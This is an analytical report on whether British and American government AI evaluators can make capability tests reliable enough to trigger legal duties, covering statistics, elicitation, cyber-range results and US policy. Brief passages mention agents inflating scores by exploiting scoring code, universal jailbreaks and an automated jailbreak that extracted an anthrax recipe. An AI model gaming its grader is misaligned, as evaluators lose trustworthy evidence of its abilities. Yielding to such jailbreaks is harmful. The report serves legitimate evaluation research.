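# Can government AI evaluators build and maintain capability tests reliable enough to trigger legal duties?

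## What must a capability test do before a legal duty can rest on it?

A capability test, which specialists call an evaluation, is a set of tasks given to an AI model to find out what it can do, with a rule for scoring the results. Some tests consist of questions, on laboratory biology for instance, and a second model grades the answers against a rubric that experts wrote. Others have the model work as an agent, using software tools to complete a long series of steps. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find text hidden in a target computer system, and in a cyber range it has to carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network. The evaluator may report the share of tasks solved. Another common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. An evaluation suite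 is the collection of tests that a body keeps for one kind of risk, such as hacking.

A trigger-grade test is valid, repeatable, timely and well documented enough for a legal duty to rest on its result. A score published by a research team changes nobody's legal position. The team might report that a model solved 45% of a set of hacking tasks, list the caveats, and revise the figure when a better method comes along. Under some proposals for regulating advanced AI, a developer whose model reached a certain score would have to add safeguards, report to a regulator or delay the release. The score would then have to settle, by a fixed date, whether the duty applies. A score that is too high would impose unwarranted costs on the company, which may well sue, while one that is too low would allow a dangerous model to be released without the safeguards.

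### The British and American evaluators

The obvious candidates to run such tests in Britain and the United States would be two government bodies that have no legal power over the companies whose models they examine.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, began testing models in November 2023, the month of the first global AI Safety Summit. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. Several AI companies committed to government testing at the summit, as the British technology trade association techUK (2024) noted. Companies have cooperated by choice since then, and AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. AISI can ask for pre-deployment access, meaning permission to test a model before its release, but cannot require it. It needs no permission to test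 an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, called the science "too nascent" for independent tests to serve as certification. The same document set out a longer-term aim that amounts to a plan for triggers, in which every capability threshold would have a group of tests and AISI would decide in advance which results count as crossing it.

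CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency within the US Commerce Department. It started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as saying of AI models at about that time, "We're not going to regulate it." On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (explained on the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page), and the centre officially became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

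Under the mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. Its place in government has become uncertain. In October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the centre. A month later ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cited two former officials who said the White House had asked for informal reporting to one of its offices. If a legal duty rested on CAISI's results, a developer could reasonably ask who had the authority to change them.

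### What the test has to get right

The test must first measure the capability named in the rule, a property measurement specialists call construct validity. For example, accuracy on mathematics problems may not measure mathematical reasoning, as Keller, Steed and Bergman point out in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's research blog. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the risks listed under the European Union's AI Act and found no questions on the capabilities central to a loss of human control over AI. A developer's scores on those questions would therefore provide no evidence about that risk.

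Dangerous capabilities are harder to test because an evaluator cannot safely ask a model to help with a real attack and must use a substitute task. Someone then has to show that success on the substitute goes with success at the real task. A test must also cover the different areas of a capability. AISI found that the same model's performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area does not show that the model is weak in the others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a ten-member group of government evaluators that includes Britain and the United States, warns that automatic scoring can favour convenient proxies over what evaluators want to measure. A valid test can also become less useful over time through saturation, when models score so close to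 the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

A score also depends on how hard the evaluator works to get it. Drawing out a model's best performance, called elicitation, involves prompts, tools, repeated attempts and a sufficient token budget. The token budget limits how much text the model may process in one attempt. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. AISI wrote in 2024 that it was still a long way from being able to claim that its results were close to the best a well-motivated attacker could achieve.

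"Best performance" is difficult to write into a legal rule because it has no natural stopping point. A novice typing plain questions and a well-funded team with custom software will get different results from the same model. AISI adjusts its effort to the kind of attacker it has in mind. A statute, or the guidance under it, would have to specify that attacker's skill and budget. Otherwise, two competent evaluators could test the same model honestly and disagree about whether it meets the legal threshold.

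Even with the effort fixed, another team has to be able to repeat the test and get the same result within a known margin. This is difficult with language models because their outputs vary from run to run even when the evaluator sets randomness to zero, partly because of how the provider's servers batch requests. The same model may also have materially different capabilities depending on which company hosts it. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and every setting. It recommends scoring all models the same way but allows the prompts to differ, because a prompt that suits one model may not show what another can do. Allowing different prompts is sensible for research, but in a dispute a developer could challenge the result on the grounds that the evaluator chose how much effort to put into prompting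 each model.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a quasi-legal text, already requires model evaluations to show internal validity (the score reflects the ability rather than a flaw in the set-up), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. How to show these properties is less settled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft of voluntary guidance in January 2026, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible testing as "only beginning to emerge".

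A test must also deliver its result before the decision is due, or the result is useless as a trigger. AISI's 2024 plan sorted its work by depth. Light, automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. Standard testing, with prompts tailored to the model and some probing by experts, takes another one to two weeks. The deepest work, which can include experiments on whether people do better at a task with the model's help, takes several weeks. AISI warned of low accuracy in the light tests and advised against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. A duty that fell due within days of the model's arrival would therefore rest on the results the evaluator trusts least. AISI saves some time through preregistration, in which staff write and approve the methods and a draft of the report before they receive the model. It has also considered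 doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, although nobody has settled how similar the two would need to be.

The tasks must stay at least partly secret. A model trained on the test questions may score higher than it would on unseen ones, a problem evaluators call contamination. AISI has withheld its detailed methods since its first months for fear of manipulation. An evaluation programme that NIST launched in July 2026 keeps its test data from developers for a similar reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Secrecy is harder to maintain when the model runs on its developer's own computers, where every prompt could be logged, and AISI has asked for guarantees against such logging. The test must also be fair, so no company should have seen more of it than its rivals. But companies need to know something about what the evaluator will measure, or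 they can hardly prepare to comply with a threshold.

Lastly, the evaluator needs a record that will withstand a challenge from a party with the money and motive to contest the result. A percentage score alone is not enough. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes scores that overstate ability because the agent found the answers or exploited the scoring code, and scores that understate it because a tool was missing or the model refused a legitimate task. The evaluator can tell which of these happened only from the step-by-step logs. The International Network advises keeping these logs in full, along with the logs of any model that acted as grader and a note of the settings that the team tried and discarded. Fixing the pass mark in advance would also protect the evaluator from the accusation that it chose the mark after seeing the score.

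The test record must also support the specific claim being made. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which deals with tests for harmful responses, observes that regulators have begun to treat safety tests as their main evidence, and argues that the useful question is which propositions a given test can establish. The claim that a model cannot do something is much larger than the claim that it failed particular tasks under particular conditions, and few test records would support the larger claim in front of a judge. A hearing that examined the full record could also expose the tasks, which would spoil them for testing the next model. Some form of confidential review therefore looks unavoidable, and a government that wanted test results to trigger legal duties would have to design it beforehand.

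### How often chance alone would set off the duty

An evaluator also has to know how often the test will go wrong for models near the line, and this can be worked out. Suppose that a duty applies to any model that solves at least 50% of the tasks in a suite, and that a particular model's true success rate is 45%. The duty should not apply. With 40 independent tasks, the model crosses the line if it happens to solve 20 or more. The chance of solving exactly k of them is C(40, k) × 0.45ᵏ × 0.55⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(40, k) is the number of ways to pick k tasks out of 40. Adding these chances up from k = 20 to k = 40 gives:

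P(20 or more out of 40) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.45ᵏ × 0.55⁴⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.32

Suppose a legal duty applies to any model that solves at least half the tasks in a test, and a model's true success rate is 45%. On a 40-task test, the model would solve 18 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the duty would wrongly apply to it about one time in three. On a 400-task test, it would solve 180 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10, and the chance of reaching the threshold of 200 would fall to about 2.5%.

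The same sum can be done for a model whose true rate is 55%, and which therefore ought to trigger the duty:

| Independent tasks | Model at 45% crosses the line | Model at 55% stays below it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32% | 21% |
| 100 | 18% | 13% |
| 400 | 2.5% | 2% |

(The columns differ because a score of exactly 50% counts as crossing.)

Adding tasks to a test improves its precision slowly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a pass-or-fail score as the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. Ten times as many tasks therefore cut the error only by a factor of about three, for example from 7.9 percentage points to 2.5.

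However many tasks a test has, evaluators must still choose the cutoff score. A model whose true success rate is exactly 50% will score below 50% nearly half the time, so evaluators who want to catch such models have to set the cutoff lower and accept more false alarms. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which discusses studies of how much models help people do harm, argues that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. It recommends at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, with a 5% rate of false alarms. To distinguish a model at 50% from one at 45% by that standard, an evaluator would need nearly 1,100 independent tasks and a cutoff of about 47.5%.

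The assumption most likely to fail is that the tasks are independent. Ten hacking challenges may all depend on the same kind of software flaw, and a model that can exploit it will tend to solve all ten, so they provide less information than ten unrelated tasks. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was 1.34 points, roughly three times the 0.44 given by the usual formula. If the tasks in the 400-task suite were related that strongly, the suite would provide little more information than 40 unrelated tasks, and the chance of wrongly triggering the duty would rise from 2.5% to about 25%.

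Repeating tasks adds less precision than the number of results suggests. An evaluator who runs each of 40 tasks ten times has 400 results, but *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test scores, comes with a warning that treating repeated samples as independent understates the error. In an example of Miller's, where difficulty is spread evenly from very easy to very hard, running 40 tasks ten times each would be about as precise as running 100 tasks once. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that the standard method of calculating error bars usually makes them far too narrow on specialised tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

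Good elicitation also uses up tasks, because an evaluator who tunes prompts on the tasks that produce the final score will overstate what the model can do. The International Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, setting aside 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and reporting results only on the rest. A suite of 400 tasks would then leave roughly 100 for the official score, and the chance of a false crossing would be back at 18%. The Network adds that the absolute number of tuning items is usually what matters, so a very large suite could set aside a smaller share of its items. But large suites of expert-written tasks are expensive.

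NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on a fixed list of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty is larger for the wider population, and two models may differ clearly on the list but not beyond it. Legislators would also have to choose which of the two triggers a duty. A rule based on the score on a named list would be easier to administer, but a rule based on the underlying ability would be closer to what they presumably have in mind. The figures above apply to the second kind of rule because they treat the tasks as a random sample.

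Weak elicitation causes the opposite mistake, in which a dangerous model fails to trigger the duty, and a longer test makes this more likely. Suppose a model could solve 55% of the tasks with good tools and a patient operator, but a hurried evaluator gets only 45% out of it. With 40 tasks, the model still passes the threshold by chance 32% of the time. With 400 tasks, it passes only 2.5% of the time, and the report shows a narrower margin of error. The usual margin of error covers random variation around the score the evaluator obtained, but not the amount by which weak elicitation lowered that score.

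### Why most laws use computing power instead

These difficulties partly explain why legislators have mostly used the amount of computation that goes into training a model as the trigger instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found that thresholds written specifically for AI rested mainly on this measure, and described any useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what can be measured. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, without having to elicit a model's capabilities or keep test tasks secret.

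The drawback of training-compute thresholds is their loose connection with danger. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a threshold, including further training of a smaller model and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) defends these thresholds only as a simple but imprecise way to pick out models that should then undergo capability tests and other scrutiny.

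Capability thresholds exist mainly in companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, explains the method. A developer names in advance a capability that would be intolerable without safeguards, such as enabling people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction, and states how and when it will test for that capability. The developer also decides how the result will affect the release.

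## What have the British and American evaluators measured, and has any decision turned on it?

Neither AISI nor CAISI has had a statutory threshold to test against. In their published work, they track trends, rank models and record what particular models can do. This work is still the best available guide to how they would cope with such a threshold, since they would presumably have to use the same staff and much the same tests.

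### Two years of British results

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of results from more than 30 AI systems. Staff normally ran every task ten times on each model and averaged the outcomes. They sort hacking tasks into four levels by the experience a human would need. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks, which require one to three years' experience, rose from less than 9% in late 2023 to about 50% in late 2025. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years' experience. The length of hacking task that models could complete half the time, measured by how long a human would take, rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months or faster.

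For biology and chemistry, AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. People with doctorates or comparable experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher. Because answering questions differs from doing laboratory work, AISI also ran experiments in which non-experts had to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol of those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI judged feasibility with a ten-point rubric, and checked the rubric by having a laboratory try some of the protocols. A legal test for biological risk would need a similar link to real laboratory work.

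The evidence on self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself onto new computers, is weaker in this respect. On 11 tasks, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. But the tasks are simplified versions of the real steps. The models also did well at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled with later ones.

The *Trends Report* could not trigger a duty on any particular company, because AISI published the results without naming the models and described its aim as showing trends. AISI also acknowledged that it may underestimate what models can do. Its staff often could not retrain a model for the test, did not give models as much computing power as they could use, and did not always build custom software around them. In one of its experiments, two weeks of concentrated work on the prompts and tools for one leading model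 raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved set-up also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that the original needed. If a legal threshold lay eight points above a model's ordinary score, the duty would apply only if the evaluators had time for that work.

### The 32-step attack

AISI's most widely noticed result concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results of two kinds of test. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then ran it on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that imitates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about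 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In July AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model succeeded once in ten attempts.

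Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model would succeed if it kept trying. The last column below, calculated from the counts, shows the range of true success rates compatible with each result:

| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions | 95% interval for the true completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
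| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

The intervals overlap so much that completions alone would not separate neighbouring models in the table. Suppose a rule imposed a duty on any model that completed the attack at least once in ten attempts. A model with a true completion rate of 30% would trigger the duty 97% of the time. One with a true rate of 5% would trigger it 40% of the time, so two equally capable models could end up with different obligations. With 100 attempts, the 5% model would almost certainly trigger it. The rule would therefore have to specify both the number of attempts and the token budget. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and found that performance was still improving at that limit.

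AISI concluded from this result that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had network access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Staff had given the model access to the network and told it to attack. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The test is strong evidence that the model can attack weakly defended systems, so it could support a legal duty triggered by that ability fairly well, but not one triggered by a threat to banks or power stations.

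AISI had a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but it got stuck in the office-computer part of the network, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A regulator who had exempted the model because of the April failure would have had to reverse the decision within weeks. A rule based on such results would also have to specify which version of a model each result covers, since these two shared a name.

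### How many months behind?

Both bodies have also measured how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones, whose parameters stay with the developer. The gap matters for policy because it is the time defenders have before a new hacking ability becomes available without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months for 2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

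AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 and the most capable open-weight model at the time, performed about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 32-step range it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treated the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also said it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly by not tailoring its methods to them. Only eight of the 70 tasks are at expert level, where a danger threshold would probably lie, so a single task can move the expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

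CAISI's main published estimate is of the same kind. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) put the results, published on 1 May, on a common scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

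P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties together from the results of many models, weighting the five domains equally. It then put ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999. GPT-5.5 would solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's model was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare costs.

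Several features of this evaluation would suit a legal setting. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check it was running the model properly. It also included tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on. The model came close to the American leaders on public science and mathematics questions, but on CAISI's private test of translating software from one programming language to another, it scored 44% against 78% for GPT-5.5.

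The hacking result, which matters most for a safety duty, was the least reliable. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the tasks in its main hacking benchmark and used the statistical model to estimate the overall score of 32%. It also capped each attempt at one million tokens, by a weighted count, whereas AISI has allowed up to 50 million on its harder hacking tasks. Using the same cap for every model makes the ranking fair, but results under a low cap are weak evidence of the most a determined attacker could do with the model.

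AISI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the two bodies' results can be compared. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models released about two months earlier. On AISI's hacking tasks it matched a model released five months earlier, and on the 32-step range it did worse than a model seven months older. CAISI put its lag across all five domains at eight months. These numbers measure different things and could all be right. But if a law applied only to models within six months of the frontier, DeepSeek V4 Pro would be covered or exempt depending on whose tests the law named.

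The joint test of Kimi K3 shows how quickly UK AISI and CAISI can work. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to make the weights available by 27 July, after which nobody could recall them. The two bodies published their assessment on 23 July. They had to run a smaller test, both to finish in a week and because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what they could run. Their overall estimate of the model's hacking ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, all involving flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. A regulator could have had that estimate before the planned release of the weights, though its margin of error was wider than for any other model in the comparison.

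### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model that describes how they and others tested it. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is an imperfect measure of the evaluators' skill, because companies decide whom to credit, and CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies left out or that were classified.

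AISI's own publications also show its strength in this work. Its testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. As of December 2025, AISI had found one in every system it tested. Finding one took an expert about ten minutes on one model, using a publicly known technique, but more than seven hours and a new technique on another model released six months later.

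Finding a flaw is in one respect easier than certifying that a model is below a threshold, because a single success proves the flaw exists. If a jailbreak works, the developer can reproduce it, and it doesn't matter how many other attempts failed, whether the tasks were representative or how good the tester was. To certify that a model is below a threshold, testers must rule out success by methods they did not try. For example, a team that gave up on the seven-hour jailbreak after six hours would have reported that the safeguards held.

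The Kimi K3 results show how much uncertainty is left even when every attempt fails. On 41 tasks, the model never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target, while the leading models achieved it on 20 on average. If the tasks were independent, zero successes in 41 would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about 7%. But they all involved the same piece of software, so the uncertainty about hacking in general is greater. In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive hacking capabilities. The credits in system cards are evidence that AISI can find weaknesses companies have missed, but they are little evidence that it could defend a finding of "below the threshold" against a critic who asked what else it had tried.

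### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In Britain the visible consequences of AISI's results have been repairs and advice, neither of which depends on a model's score reaching a set threshold. Companies learn of flaws and can fix them before or after release, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's computer security agency, has urged organisations to strengthen their defences as models improve.

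The US government went much further in 2026, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. These decisions are the closest thing so far to the duties a capability trigger would impose. According to Transformer, CAISI was only peripherally involved. Its staff appear to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, formally made the decision, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

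This account deserves some caution because it draws on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting, and the article argues for a stronger CAISI. Test results may also have influenced officials in ways that outsiders cannot see, and evaluators had measured the hacking ability that worried those officials. But even a flawless test could not have worked as a trigger, because nobody in the government had to follow CAISI's findings and no threshold had been set in advance. Without a threshold, Anthropic could not have known which result would bring on the controls or which would lift them.

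Officials also became involved in choosing who could use the models. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the companies needed government approval for the lists of partners given early access to certain advanced models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed this.

### A threshold set by the NSA

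A capability finding does have an official role under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking capabilities of AI models. It also required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a particular model qualifies after consulting other officials. The order does not mention CAISI. CAISI's parent body, NIST, has a consulting role in designing the process, but the NSA director does not have to consult it about particular models.

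The designation has little formal effect. A developer may ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under the Federal Register text, this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval before release, and the order creates no rights enforceable in court. In *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray still saw a significant change, describing the arrangement as voluntary in form but as the administration's first direct engagement with testing advanced models before deployment.

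The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through it with leading AI companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials did not intend to publish it and that only participating companies would see the details.

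What has come out suggests that the line is a vague one. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that nobody had clearly defined either of the last two conditions. A mixed group of administration officials would run the reviews, and companies should submit models in nearly finished form. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. If so, it leaves out the models that AISI and CAISI can test without anyone's permission, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, on which CAISI has published its most detailed recent results. (The administration stopped CAISI's own assessment reports in June, according to Transformer, though the joint report on Kimi K3 appeared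 in July.)

Unlike the improvised decisions on Mythos and GPT-5.6, the order supplies some parts of a working trigger. It calls for a dedicated test and a threshold, and it names an official to apply them. Thirty days would be enough for the standard testing that AISI described in 2024 and for some of its deeper work. Classification protects the tasks from leaking into training data. The order also lets the government share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", which could give them some idea of how close their models are to the threshold.

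The order has serious weaknesses, though. Its threshold covers only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model. Developers can avoid the test by staying out of the process. Outside experts cannot check whether the tasks measure what the threshold is meant to capture, or how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, so no judge is likely to examine the testing record under it and settle whether that record could survive a challenge.

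The designation may matter more in practice than the order suggests. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) treats the arrangement as effectively a licensing system. If officials now decide which partners may use a model, a finding that the model is covered could delay or narrow its release, whatever the legal text says. The public has no good way to find out whether this happens. The NSA has taken a key role in the testing, but its deputy director would not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In the autumn the administration declined to give key documents about it to a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom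 of Information Act, despite an agreement the two had reached in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

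## Can governments hire and keep the people who build these tests?

Test results will depend on a small group of specialists who write the tasks, run the models and defend the scores, whoever sets the threshold. Many of them could earn several times their government pay at the companies whose models they test. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, argues in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that the federal government is "structurally unable" to do its essential work on AI, including assessing model capabilities relevant to national security. It gives low pay as one of the main reasons. AISI's record is a good test of that claim, because AISI hires under a very similar pay limit.

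### The jobs and the numbers

A hacking test suite needs at least four kinds of worker. Security specialists build the vulnerable systems and plan the attacks the model must carry out. (For a biology suite, scientists write the questions and grading rubrics.) Elicitation engineers refine the model's prompts and tools. Infrastructure engineers keep many attempts running on isolated computers and preserve the logs. Statisticians decide how many tasks and attempts the test needs and calculate the margin of error.

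Governments already employ some of these people. CAISI's scoring of DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests it has capable statisticians. Intelligence agencies train hackers, and AISI has hired some of its staff from them, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article in The Star. Infrastructure engineers are expensive, but the whole software industry trains them.

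Elicitation engineers are probably the scarcest staff, because few employers outside the AI companies can give people much practice on unreleased models. Their work also makes a large difference to the score, as AISI found in a two-week experiment with one model's prompts and tools.

The Star's article describes related work, the search for jailbreaks. Four AISI experts asked a chatbot for help making anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. Xander Davies, who leads the team, was 25. His age suggests that able newcomers can learn this work within a few years, so a government does not have to compete only for industry veterans.

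The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people whom AISI hired at senior pay without open competition, with dates from April to October 2025. Seven were software or research engineers or their managers. The others included heads of testing and alignment, a data scientist and a chief information security officer. None had biology, chemistry or offensive hacking in their job title. The list is consistent with AISI having to pay most for engineers, though titles can hide a specialism and AISI may hire scientists at lower pay or by other routes. AISI was already looking for engineers in January 2024, when adverts carried by WiredGov said that research engineers would work in all of its research teams.

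The total size of both bodies is uncertain. The AI Security Institute's *About* page reports more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, while The Star gives roughly 100 employees in total. Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff, so CAISI would have at most 33 people if AISI employs 100, and at most 66 if AISI employs 200. Either way, CAISI can have only a few people for each kind of risk, and one resignation could leave a test suite with nobody who fully understands it.

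### Salary and shares

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its technical pay scale in a job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, which closed on 30 August 2026. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, which includes an ordinary civil service salary and a "technical allowance". At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, almost half of the total.

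The government adds a pension contribution of 28.97%, but only on the base. At the top level this comes to about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if it applied to the full £145,000. The AI Security Institute's *Delivery Manager- AI & Future of Work Unit*, an advert for a non-research post in the British government's AI directorate, offered £54,415 to £64,995. AISI's lowest technical level starts at the top of that range.

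The £145,000 limit does not apply to AISI's senior leaders, according to The Star. It also does not cover all government AI jobs. Dunton (2026), in *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*, reported a salary of up to £163,000 for an official who would coordinate the use of AI across departments.

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most US federal staff below executive rank, had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025. The America First Policy Institute describes several ways to pay more. Agencies can add bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal human resources agency. A 25% bonus would bring someone on the maximum salary to $244,000. Agencies can also make smaller cash awards. Total pay could not exceed $250,600 in 2025, but the personnel office can lift that limit by granting "critical position pay".

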